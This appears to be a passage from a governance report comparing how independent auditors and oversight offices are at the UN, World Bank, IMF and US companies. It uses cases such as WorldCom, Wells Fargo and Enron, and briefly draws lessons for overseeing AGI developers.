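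Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that approved Ueland, agrees that GAO does good work, but says that waste and fraud still grew under Dodaro because Congress did not act on its recommendations. The implementation rate doesn't show whether he is right, because a minor change to a form counts as much as a major reform. An agency can raise its rate by making small fixes to its purchasing rules while ignoring a finding that its leaders broke the law.

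## Oversight offices of international organizations

The oversight offices of international organizations depend on large groups of states that often disagree, whereas the US Government Accountability Office depends on one legislature. The United Nations (UN) has 193 members. The World Bank, which lends for development, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, have nearly as many. The World Bank and the IMF each have a board of 25 executive directors, who act for the members and whose votes roughly follow their countries' financial stakes.

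None of the three organizations has a close competitor, and national courts have little power over them. If an auditor comes into conflict with management, the member states are usually the only outside parties that can help.

### Immunity from national courts

A 1946 treaty protects the UN from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives its immunity. Without this protection, one country's judges could interfere with an organization that belongs to all its members. But immunity also blocks legitimate complaints. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the UN was immune, so no judge decided whether it had been negligent.

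The IMF has similar immunity under its founding treaty, while the World Bank's is somewhat narrower. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), people living near an Indian coal plant sued the arm of the World Bank that lends to companies. The US Supreme Court held that American law gives international organizations only the immunity it gives foreign governments, which does not cover some commercial activities. An organization still has any broader immunity that its treaty grants.

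The US inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in 2025 could challenge the legality of their dismissals in federal court, but a dismissed UN auditor would normally have to use the UN's internal tribunals. Employees of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office take employment disputes to arbitration, according to the office's *Terms of Reference*.

Immunity can also stop a finding from reaching a court. UN investigators cannot prosecute anyone, so they refer suspected crimes to national authorities. If immunity covers an official's conduct, the secretary-general, who runs the UN's staff, decides whether to waive it. If the suspect were the secretary-general, the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, would decide.

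### The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in July 1994. The United States had threatened to withhold some of its contributions unless the UN set up something like an inspector general. OIOS audits, inspects, evaluates and investigates. According to its *Mission and Mandate*, it issues more than 200 reports and 800 recommendations a year.

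The head of the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services has much stronger protection than a US inspector general. The secretary-general chooses the head after consulting member states and may remove the head only for cause. The General Assembly must approve both decisions. In April 2025 the UN General Assembly (2025) reaffirmed that the head serves a single five-year term. It will next review the office at its 84th session, which opens in 2029.

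These rules do not make the office fully independent. The UN General Assembly established it "under the authority of the Secretary-General" (*Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services*, 1995). The secretary-general proposes the UN's budget and has a say in senior appointments. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that some UN bodies paid for their own audits, and that their managers could refuse an audit or refuse to pay for it.

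Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former auditor general of Sweden, became head of OIOS in 2005. Ban Ki-moon took over as secretary-general in 2007 and replaced his predecessor's senior managers, but Ahlenius's legal protection kept her in office. IPS's *UN*, a news agency report, notes that she was the only official of her rank to keep her post, because her appointment had come through the Assembly.

She had less control over her staff. When she left in July 2010, she gave Ban a 50-page end-of-assignment report. It soon reached the *Washington Post*, where Lynch (2010) reported that she accused Ban of undermining her efforts to fight corruption. She also accused him of thwarting her attempts to hire staff and trying to set up a rival investigations unit, according to UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome as he reviews accusations* (2010). Global Issues' *U.N.'s Message to Whistleblowers*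 (2010) quotes her as writing that Ban had "strived to control" oversight when he should have supported it.

The most specific dispute was over who would head investigations. Ahlenius wanted to appoint Robert Appleton, a former US prosecutor who had led the UN's Procurement Task Force, a temporary unit that investigated corrupt contracts. Ban blocked the appointment. He said he had followed UN procedures, and his aides argued that Ahlenius had not properly considered women for the job.

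Ban's chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, wrote a seven-page rebuttal of her report. At a press conference, Angela Kane, the head of management, called the report an internal management tool with many inaccuracies. Ban regretted the leak but told his advisers that he welcomed constructive criticism.

Ahlenius was a departing official with a grievance, and her report was very personal, so her account of Ban's motives deserves some caution. The recruitment rules had a proper purpose, and an auditor should not be free to ignore them. But even if Ban was right about the rules, he was deciding who could lead investigations of his own staff. The Assembly already had an independent committee to advise it on OIOS's budget, and it could have asked a similar body to judge whether Ahlenius had followed the rules.

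Member states can also end work that embarrasses them, even though a rule stops the secretary-general from dismissing the head of OIOS. The Procurement Task Force closed at the end of 2008, after member states declined to keep it going. Russia and Singapore, whose nationals it had investigated, were among its critics.

The office is also vulnerable when its head's term ends. Reuters' *Ex-United Nations official Inga-Britt Ahlenius is critical of Ban Ki-moon's leadership* reported that Ban had not named Ahlenius's successor a week after she left. Before the next change, in 2015, the UN General Assembly urged him to arrange the succession in time. It also repeated a general rule that a senior post should not pass to someone of the same nationality as the person leaving it. This makes it harder for one country to capture the office but excludes some qualified candidates.

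### The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency

The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) investigates fraud and corruption in projects the Bank finances, such as when a construction firm wins a road contract by listing bridges it never built among its past projects. INT also investigates the Bank's own staff and suppliers.

INT investigates firms but does not punish them. It sends its evidence to a separate official, the suspension and debarment officer, who can temporarily suspend a firm and recommend a penalty. The firm can then appeal to a Sanctions Board, which considers the case afresh. The usual penalty is debarment, which bars the firm from Bank-financed contracts, often until it improves its controls. Other development banks may enforce the same ban.

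The latest annual figures cover the year to June 2025. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Bank's report, gives these numbers:

| Stage | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 4,984 | 4,268 |
| Complaints that INT could act on | 354 | 371 |
| External investigations opened | 56 | 65 |
| External investigations completed | 61 | 54 |
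| Sanctions cases sent to the debarment officer | 13 | 19 |

The officer returned several matters to INT because the evidence was insufficient, and over the past five years the Sanctions Board often imposed shorter debarments than the officer had recommended. This is an encouraging sign that someone checks the investigators' work. But most of these cases concern outside contractors, so they are weak evidence of whether INT could investigate the Bank's president.

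INT's reporting line makes that doubtful. The Bank's president appoints the head of INT, who reports directly to the president, while the board's Audit Committee oversees the unit. The World Bank's late-2025 job notice, *Vice President of Integrity*, offers a four-year term, mentions no protection against removal and describes the head as a key member of the senior management team. On 29 April, after about four months with an acting head, the World Bank (2026) announced the appointment of Maria Thestrup, who came from Gavi, an international vaccine organization.

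This arrangement survived a thorough review in 2007. That February, Paul Wolfowitz, then the Bank's president, consulted the board and set up a panel under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Wolfowitz had appointed INT's head, Suzanne Rich Folsom, who was also his counselor. Before the panel finished, he resigned over his part in arranging a pay rise for his partner, a Bank employee. A group of executive directors examined the matter.

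Volcker, Gaviria and colleagues (2007), in *Independent Panel Review of The World Bank Group*, found INT's staff dedicated and competent, but also found serious operational problems and severe strains with the departments that ran the Bank's projects. They recommended several changes:

- The head of INT should become a vice president and stop acting as the president's counselor, but should still report to the president.
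- An outside advisory board should protect INT's independence and hold it to account.
- A unit within INT should help project staff prevent corruption, while another part of the Bank took the lead on prevention.
- When INT found corruption in a project, a named managing director should be responsible for the Bank's response.
- INT should normally disclose its final reports.

The Bank accepted the recommendations in January 2008 (World Bank 2008). It created the advisory board that September, appointed INT's first vice president and began publishing edited versions of investigation reports. It has since blurred one of the panel's distinctions, as the 2025 job notice for the head of INT again lists advising senior management among the main duties. Under Wolfowitz, the head of INT was formally his counselor.

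The panel had a reasonable case for keeping the reporting line to the president. Project managers want their projects to go ahead, and they find it harder to ignore investigators who have the president's backing. But that backing doesn't help if the president is the one who needs investigating. The panel also left the president the final decision on publishing INT's reports, as *Volcker Report Urges More Transparency at World Bank* (2007) pointed out, and the advisory board's advice wasn't binding.

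The review may not have been safe for INT's staff. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's anti-corruption "charade"* (2010) reports a US whistleblower group's allegation that Folsom learned which of her staff had spoken to the reviewers and what they had said. The group relied on accounts published by the Bank's internal tribunal. The allegation does not prove that she retaliated, but anyone who reviews an audit office needs to protect its staff from the head of that office.

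Relying on the board for support is awkward for INT because some directors represent countries that provide much of the Bank's money, while others represent the countries where INT investigates. The directors can agree on acting against a contractor who steals, but they may be less united when the evidence implicates a minister.

### The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office

The IMF created its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) in 2001 to judge how well the organization had done its work. The office reports to the IMF's executive board. The board alone selects the office's director, though the IMF notes that the board may consult management.

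The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office serves one six-year term, which the board can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances, and cannot join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. The director chooses the office's employees, most of whom must come from outside the IMF, and prepares a budget that the board approves separately from management's. In 2015 that budget was 0.5 percent of the IMF's total, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015). The equivalent office at the World Bank received 1.2 percent of the Bank's budget.

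These rules also have weaknesses. The board can end the director's appointment at any time, and the terms of reference list no grounds it must prove. Evaluators who come from the IMF's staff can return to their old department, or an equivalent job, if they leave within six years. They may therefore hesitate to criticize people they expect to work for again.

In 2011 the office published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, which found that between 2004 and 2007 the IMF had given few clear warnings of the coming crisis and had often praised the financial practices that helped cause it. The report attributed these failures to groupthink and a belief that large, rich economies were unlikely to suffer such a crisis. It also found that some staff were reluctant to challenge the governments of powerful members, and that some feared dissent would damage their careers.

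That report is good evidence that an office that reports to the board can criticize both management and the IMF's culture. But it appeared more than two years after the crisis, when hardly anyone disputed that the IMF had missed it, and the managing director for most of the period had left. Publishing the same criticism in 2006 would have been much harder.

The office's 2016 report on the IMF's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal found that IMF staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels. The evaluators could not find written records on some sensitive matters, and in some cases could not determine who had made a decision or what that person had known. The IMF's board was also little involved early on, although its own policy for unusually large loans required it to be.

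The director has a right to information from management and staff, except material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. That right does not help if nobody kept a record or the record is missing. An auditor at an AGI developer would have the same difficulty learning why managers released a model if they had made the decision in private messages. The auditor would need rules about what managers must record and where they must keep it, and would have to check those records before a dispute began.

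The office also works too slowly to stop a mistake. Under its terms of reference, it should avoid interfering with current operations, including lending programmes. The evaluation came out more than six years after the IMF approved its first loan to Greece in May 2010.

The executive board is only partly an outside body, since the managing director chairs it and it approves the loans that the office later evaluates. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation* makes this point and argues that the office should keep a strict distance from the board. The argument is sound, though a managing director might also prefer an evaluator with less support from the board. The office's current director, Pablo Moreno, was on the board when it chose him in October 2022, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and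 releases 2023 work plan* (2022). An evaluation of the two years before his appointment would therefore cover decisions he took part in.

### How the three designs compare

| Part of independence | UN: OIOS | World Bank: INT | IMF: IEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Secretary-general, with the Assembly's approval | President | Executive board |
| Removal | Only for cause, with the Assembly's approval | Job notice mentions no protection | At any time, with the board's approval |
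| Length of term | Five years, not renewable | Four years; job notice does not rule out renewal | Six years, not renewable |
| Budget | Secretary-general proposes, Assembly approves; some audited bodies have paid for their own audits | Part of the Bank's budget | Director proposes, board approves separately |
| Access to information | UN staff and records | Bank staff and records, plus rights to inspect contractors | IMF management and staff, except lawyer-client material |
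| Who receives reports | Secretary-general and Assembly | President, with oversight by the board's Audit Committee | Board, usually followed by publication |
| After a finding | UN managers act; OIOS tracks its recommendations | Separate officials decide penalties for firms; managers deal with the project | Board draws conclusions; management makes changes |

Disagreement among states can protect an auditor whose removal needs their approval. A secretary-general who wanted to dismiss the head of OIOS would have to win over states that distrust each other, some of which would probably want the auditor to stay. But disagreement also makes it harder for states to help the auditor through joint decisions, such as increasing a budget or settling a dispute over hiring.

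States need less agreement when each can exercise a right alone. Under the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B and 54/244* (2004), any member state can ask to see OIOS reports that the office has not sent to the Assembly, so one suspicious government can start asking questions without persuading the other 192. The head of OIOS can still edit or withhold a report for reasons such as confidentiality.

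If the IMF's evaluation office gives information to one executive director, the others can have it too, so the office cannot quietly favour one bloc. In an international AGI consortium, similar rules could help a minority of members discover a problem, although those members would still need enough votes to make management fix it.

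## The chief audit executive's reporting line inside a company

A company's chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. The functional line goes to the board, normally through its audit committee, and covers the audit plan, the findings, and the chief audit executive's appointment and removal. The administrative line goes to an executive and covers daily matters such as office space and expenses. For example, a chief audit executive who wants to add a troubled software project to the year's audits takes that to the committee, while an executive approves the hotel bill for a visit to the project's offices.

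It is impractical for part-time board members to approve expense claims, so the chief audit executive unavoidably has some link to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors also considers this link useful, because an auditor who reports to the chief executive has easier access to senior managers and more authority to challenge them.

*Ethics and Pressure*, Rittenberg's analysis of a 2015 global survey of internal auditors, found that 72 percent of chief audit executives reported functionally to a board or audit committee. Only 26 percent also reported to one administratively, while 49 percent reported administratively to the chief executive and 15 percent to the chief financial officer. At North American companies, the share reporting administratively to the chief financial officer was higher, at 36 percent.

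Chief audit executives at listed and privately held companies still mostly report administratively to the finance chief, according to the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which surveyed 373 chief audit executives in late 2025. The listed companies expected to spend 34 percent of their audit plans on financial reporting, so their auditors do much of their work in areas the finance chief runs. In *What Lies Beneath the Pulse*, a column on the previous year's survey, Jacka complained that only 35 percent of respondents reported administratively to the chief executive.

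### What the standards ask of a board

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, divide their rules about the reporting line into "requirements", which apply to the chief audit executive, and "essential conditions", which describe what the board and senior management need to do for internal audit to work.

| Matter | The board's part | Management's part |
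|---|---|---|
| Charter, which sets out internal audit's powers and reporting lines | Approves it | Comments on it |
| Appointment and removal | Authorizes both | Gives the board its views |
| Pay and appraisal | Gives management its views | Decides, after asking the board |
| Budget | Approves it and discusses at least yearly whether it is sufficient | Works with the board to provide enough money and staff |
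| Access to records and people | Works with management to make it unrestricted | Supports it throughout the company |
| Private meetings | Meets the auditor periodically without senior managers; the guidance suggests at least once a year, ideally every quarter | Stays out, though the auditor should normally tell managers that the meeting took place |

The reporting line is weakest on pay, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the auditor without the board can still decide her bonus after hearing the board's opinion of her. The previous edition of the standards listed board approval of the auditor's pay as an example of functional reporting, so the new edition requires less on this point. The administrative line also matters more than its name suggests, since the institute's examples of administrative matters include reviewing the chief audit executive's performance and handling the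 audit budget before the board approves it.

Once a year the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that internal audit is independent, and report anything that may have compromised its independence. One of the institute's examples of such a problem is an auditor who reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury department, which the finance chief also runs. Many listed companies presumably have this problem whenever they audit their treasury.

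The standards cannot bind anyone outside the profession. If the board or management rejects an essential condition, the chief audit executive must explain what harm this could do and discuss alternatives. She may then agree that the condition is unnecessary, as long as she documents the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. If she does not agree, she should record the refusal and make the record available to the outside assessor who reviews internal audit at least once every five years. That might embarrass a company that cares about its rating. But management decides the pay of the executive who must resist it, and an AI developer could change greatly in the five years that may pass between reviews.

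The definition of "board" is also loose. Where an organization has no board or similar body, the term can mean the head of the organization and its senior managers. A state AGI project without a board could therefore treat its own director as the board, and its auditor could follow the standards while reporting to no outside body. The standards also don't direct an auditor to go outside the organization if the board ignores her, and they forbid her to disclose confidential information to unauthorized people unless she has a legal or professional duty to do so.

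A law could impose requirements on companies that the internal audit profession cannot. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *CAE Bulletin* (2026) announced in April that the institute was calling for changes to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main US law on corporate financial controls, to define internal audit's role clearly.

### WorldCom: past the finance chief to the committee

In June 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, then one of the largest American telephone companies, exposed an accounting fraud. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit, reported functionally to the audit committee and administratively to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud.

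WorldCom paid other companies to carry its customers' calls over their networks. A company must deduct running costs like these from its profit immediately, but Sullivan's staff recorded billions of dollars of them as investment, as if WorldCom had bought long-lasting equipment. This spread the cost over future years and made current profits look much higher.

Cooper's team had mostly examined how efficiently WorldCom operated and left the accounts to the external auditor, Arthur Andersen. In the spring of 2002, the team began to examine capital spending and found large entries that nobody could explain. Team member Gene Morse had wide access to the accounting system, so he could trace the entries without asking the finance staff for each record. The team did much of the work at night to avoid attention.

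When Sullivan learned of the audit, he asked Cooper to postpone it until later in the year. She went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee. The team then questioned the controller, David Myers, who admitted that he could not justify the entries. On 20 June the auditors presented their findings to the committee. Sullivan could not persuade the committee that his accounting was legitimate, and the board dismissed him within days. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misstated about $3.8 billion over five quarters. It filed for bankruptcy the next month, and investigators later found that the fraud was much larger.

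The line to the committee mattered because, if Cooper had answered only to Sullivan, he could have ordered her to drop the audit, and no one in the company would have had the job of hearing her complaint. But the false entries had gone on for more than a year, partly because internal audit did not normally look where Sullivan was hiding them. The team was also lucky that KPMG had just replaced Arthur Andersen as external auditor, after prosecutors charged Andersen over its work for another client. KPMG had never approved these accounts, so it had no past decision to defend.

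### Wells Fargo: a line that did not carry the warning

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, spent years opening accounts that customers had not asked for, because the bank pressed them to meet very high sales targets. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in 2013, three years before regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed $185 million in penalties on the bank.

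David Julian was Wells Fargo's chief auditor for seven years, including part of the sales scandal, and had a direct line to the board's audit committee. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, brought charges against Julian and his deputy, Paul McLinko. Global Relay's *OCC settles with ex-Wells Fargo internal auditors for $150,000* says they were accused of failing to detect, document and escalate the bank's illegal sales practices.

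An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, sided with the OCC. On 14 January 2025 the agency's acting head, Michael Hsu, upheld the judge's findings, and the OCC (2025) fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both men appealed to a federal court. Banking Dive quoted McLinko's lawyer as saying that judges who did not work for the agency would finally hear the case.

In April 2025 the OCC (2025), now under new leadership, settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, ending the case and the appeal. Both men also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that neither admitted wrongdoing. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, the agency later dropped a $10 million penalty against Claudia Russ Anderson, a former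 risk executive at the bank, as her appeal approached a hearing. The OCC has no remaining proceedings against former Wells Fargo executives.

The settlements neither clear Julian nor prove the case against him. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* gives his side and reports that the OCC first sought $2 million, then raised its demand to $7 million after he refused to settle. He also said he was pushed into early retirement at 58. Whoever was to blame, the abuses went on for years even though the chief auditor had a direct line to the audit committee.

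A reporting line is useful only if the auditor chooses to report problems through it. At a large bank, several departments handle complaints about sales staff, and an auditor may assume that one of them is dealing with the problem. Staying silent is also usually safer for the auditor personally. A regulator that can fine auditors for keeping quiet makes silence riskier, but the OCC's threat is less convincing because its penalties shrank by 98 percent after five years of litigation.

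### How often executives lean on auditors

The best-known figures on pressure come from *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a book by Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg for the institute's research foundation. The two ran a short survey of North American chief audit executives, which 494 answered according to the Journal of Accountancy. They also held a focus group, and Miller describes 23 interviews with people at large companies, global organizations and government bodies. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

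- 54.7 percent of the chief audit executives had at least once received an instruction to omit or change an important finding.
- 49.0 percent had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5 percent had received an instruction to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

These answers cover whole careers, so they do not mean that half of all companies are suppressing audit findings at any given time. Auditors with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. An executive who asks for a change to a finding is sometimes right, because auditors make mistakes.

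The figure was lower in Rittenberg's larger global survey, where 29 percent of chief audit executives said they had at some point been directed to suppress or significantly modify a "valid" finding, and another 5 percent preferred not to answer. Even at this lower figure, such instructions are fairly common. The word "valid" excludes cases where the auditor later accepted the correction, which may explain part of the gap.

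Among the chief audit executives who had felt this pressure, 38 percent named the chief executive as a source and 24 percent named the finance chief, the two people most likely to be their administrative bosses. Pressure sometimes also came from the bodies they report to functionally, as 12 percent named the board and 6 percent the audit committee. When Rittenberg asked a smaller group of 278 what the pressure was about, at least 70 percent said that the finding would reflect badly on important operational managers. Far fewer cited misuse of company money.

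Companies can punish a stubborn auditor without dismissing her. Asked what had happened after they or their team stood firm, 33 percent of respondents reported being excluded from meetings and 18 percent reported losing opportunities, while only 1 percent reported a pay cut. These figures probably miss some of the worst cases, because auditors who lost their jobs and left the profession would not have answered. Still, a board's control over removal does not prevent exclusion from meetings, which may keep the auditor from learning what to audit next.

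### Auditors who fear the audit committee

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) found that internal auditors spoke less freely to the board than to management, contrary to the assumption behind most rules on reporting lines. In their experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud at a company. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the assessment would go to management or directly to the audit committee.

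The auditors assessed fraud risk as lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They also felt more personally threatened by telling the committee about a high risk than by telling management, and Norman and colleagues concluded that this had led them to lower their assessments.

The result makes sense if the auditor expects to keep working with the managers. If she warns the finance chief, he can take it as advice and fix the problem quietly. Warning the committee is closer to accusing him, and if the warning proves exaggerated, she has antagonized him for no benefit. The committee might also ask why she did not find the problem sooner.

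This does not make reporting to management better. A frank warning does little good if it goes only to the person committing the fraud, as it would have at WorldCom. The auditors were also assessing an invented case, with no career at stake and no long relationship with a committee chair. Miller and Rittenberg found that a strong relationship with the committee's chair helped auditors withstand pressure, provided the committee was truly independent. A committee that hears from its auditor only when something is badly wrong will probably get more cautious reports than one that talks to her every month.

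### Where the dependence remains

A chief audit executive can have a charter, a board that controls her dismissal and a private meeting every quarter, and still depend on management for most of what she needs to do her job. In North America, 61 percent of respondents to the 2015 survey said management was ultimately responsible for their appraisal. Simon Nyazenga, an audit executive in Zimbabwe whom Rittenberg quotes, said the audit committee usually accepts management's appraisal. In such a company, the board may believe it is judging its auditor when it is mostly relying on the opinion of the managers she audits.

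The chief audit executive also depends on the company for funding. According to the Internal Audit Foundation, the share of chief audit executives who called their funding insufficient rose from 22 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Most of these shortfalls may have ordinary commercial causes. But a budget cut is also a convenient way to weaken an auditor, because the board will often find it hard to tell a retaliatory cut from a routine one.

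Executives also have more contact with the board than the auditor does. Miller describes an executive who influenced the conclusion of the chief executive and the board by giving them his own version of events before the auditor could present her results. In another case, a chief executive refused to meet the auditor, on a lawyer's advice, so that he would have no direct knowledge of the problem. Neither executive changed the auditor's formal reporting line to the board.

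Rittenberg advises auditors to build strong relationships with the board and to be prepared to leave if the company disregards their professional ethics (Wisconsin School of Business, *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings*, 2015). Leaving would be harder at a sole AGI developer, whose specialists have few other places to work.

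## Audit committees since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and whether they check management

When the American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, an accounting professor chaired its audit committee, which consisted of outside directors. But one member, the British politician John Wakeham, was earning $6,000 a month from Enron as a consultant. Another ran a Texas cancer centre that had received large donations from Enron and its chairman. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the collapse reported that the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the audit committee in 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, but the directors did little about it.

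Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom's internal auditors exposed the fraud there. The act gave audit committees more power and barred their members from taking fees like Wakeham's. Later research suggests that companies with independent committees keep somewhat more reliable accounts. There is much less evidence that these committees can restrain a dominant founder or chief executive.

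### What the act changed

Stock exchange rules from December 1999 already required large listed companies to have at least three audit committee members with no relationship that might compromise their independence. A board could make an exception for one member (Klein, 2000, *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*).

Section 301 of the act left boards much less discretion. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short. The SEC did this in 2003 by adopting Rule 10A-3, in a release called *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The current text, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, has five main requirements:

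- **Members:** Everyone on the committee must be an independent member of the board.
- **External auditor:** The committee appoints, pays and oversees the accounting firm, which reports directly to it. The committee also settles disputes between the firm and management about the accounts.
- **Complaints:** The committee must set up a way to handle complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees.
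- **Advisers:** The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts.
- **Money:** The company must pay for the external auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs, and the committee decides how much is appropriate.

The last of these is a stronger right to funding than US inspectors general or most chief audit executives have. If a finance chief says there is no budget for an outside lawyer, the committee can hire one anyway and the company has to pay.

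The complaints channel covers only accounting, accounting controls and auditing. An engineer would have no right to use it to report that an AI developer had skipped its safety tests, unless the matter affected the accounts. Rule 10A-3 also does not mention internal audit, so a company could comply with it while its finance chief hired and dismissed the head of internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

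The rule does not apply to companies that have not listed their shares. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member at first, but a majority must be independent after 90 days and all members after a year.

Section 407 of the act requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. According to a law firm's summary in Mondaq (2003), critics of the SEC's first draft thought it defined the term so strictly that very few people could be sure of qualifying. The final definition is looser and can include someone who has supervised accountants without being one, such as a retired chief executive.

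Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* explains that Nasdaq's own rules build on Rule 10A-3. The New York Stock Exchange's rules do too. Both exchanges require most companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board and to let independent directors choose new ones.

### What counts as independent

Under Rule 10A-3, audit committee members are independent if they accept no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from their pay as directors, and are not "affiliated" with it. Being affiliated mainly means controlling the company or working as an executive of a business that does. Someone who owns no more than 10 percent of the voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling the company.

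The table applies these conditions to some typical relationships.

| The director... | Does Rule 10A-3 bar the director from the audit committee? |
|---|---|
| Earns a consulting fee from the company | Yes, however small the fee |
| Has a spouse who earns one | Yes |
| Has an adult child, living elsewhere, who earns one | No |
| Is a partner in a law firm that advises the company | Yes |
| Holds most of the votes in the company | Yes |
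| Runs a charity to which the company donates | Not normally |
| Has been a close friend of the chief executive for 20 years | No |
| Has a seat on the board because the chief executive suggested it | No |

Wakeham could not serve on a listed company's audit committee today while taking his consulting fee, but the head of the cancer centre probably could. The exchanges' own tests close some gaps, for example by excluding recent employees and executives' close relatives. The exchanges also ask boards to consider whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgement. A board could decide that a friendship would, but the directors would have to say so about a colleague, who might also be a friend of the board's chair.

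A legal definition of independence reasonably focuses on money, because money is easier to check than loyalty. But a director who takes no consulting fees may still value the seat for its pay, prestige and contacts, and may want to stay on good terms with whoever provided it.

### Whether independent committees go with better accounts

Researchers often look for signs that managers have manipulated profits. A company's profit usually differs from the cash it takes in, because accountants count some sales before customers pay and spread the cost of equipment over several years. These adjustments are called accruals. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but takes in only $70 million in cash, a gap of $30 million. If similar companies with the same sales growth and amount of equipment would show a gap of $20 million, the remaining $10 million is "abnormal". It might be a sign of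 manipulation, or the company might be unusual.

Klein's 2002 article, the best-known study of this kind, reports that companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, and that abnormal accruals rose sharply when a committee became less independent. The effects were strongest where outside directors were in the minority.

Klein's 2000 working paper, which has the same title, gives more reason for caution. It uses 687 observations of large American companies, from annual meetings between July 1991 and June 1993. One of its estimates implies that abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies whose audit committees had an independent majority. But only about 90 observations lacked such a majority, so the comparison depends on a fairly small group. In simpler versions of the analysis, the effect disappeared when Klein set the threshold for independent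 members at 40 or 60 percent instead of 50.

In Klein's sample, 87 percent of audit committees already had an independent majority, but only 43 percent were completely independent. The act's main change to membership was therefore to require complete independence, and Klein found no significant benefit from that step.

This kind of evidence was central to the law professor Roberta Romano's criticism of the act. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she reviewed the existing research and concluded that it mostly did not support requiring completely independent audit committees. She argued that Congress had legislated hastily under pressure from the scandals and an approaching election, and that companies should be free to opt out.

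Romano was right that the evidence for complete independence was thin. But some of the studies she reviewed measured profits or share prices, and a committee could prevent an occasional disaster without making the average company more profitable. The case for letting companies opt out is also weakest where a check is most useful, because a chief executive with something to hide would be the most eager to opt out and would probably be good at persuading the board to agree.

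Research on the period after the act has not settled whether audit committees check management. Szerwo (2020) did not find that companies' changes to their audit committees improved their accounts. One possible reason is that other parts of the act, such as the requirement that chief executives personally certify the accounts, improved reporting at every company. Szerwo's preferred explanation is a shortage of good candidates, since every listed company suddenly wanted financial experts and the job had become much more demanding. The shortage might be worse if audit committees were required to include AI experts.

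Directors have some personal reasons to take the work seriously. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that had to correct their published earnings between 1997 and 2001. Lawsuits and official penalties rarely hurt the outside directors. But at companies that had overstated their earnings, 48 percent of directors left within three years, against 33 percent at companies that had performed similarly without a correction. The 15-percentage-point difference is a better measure of the penalty than the 48 percent, because directors also leave companies that are just doing badly.

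Some directors seem to leave before their company misstates its accounts. *More than solely reactive*, which uses data from 2004 to 2020, found that audit committee members were more likely to leave companies that later corrected their accounts than companies that did not. This was true at every stage, even before the misstatement occurred. Leaving early may protect a director's reputation, but it doesn't warn shareholders unless the director explains why, and it gives a dishonest chief executive a vacancy to fill.

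### Real and ceremonial oversight

Accrual statistics cannot show what happens in a committee's meetings. Researchers who interview participants distinguish substantive oversight, in which directors ask hard questions and can change the outcome, from ceremonial oversight. A ceremonial committee meets as often as it should and keeps proper minutes, but it mainly makes the company look well run.

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at American listed companies for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009). Many described serious efforts to monitor the accounts and said they tried to avoid joining ceremonial committees. The interviews also revealed practices that looked more ceremonial, so the same legal rules seem to produce both serious and ceremonial committees.

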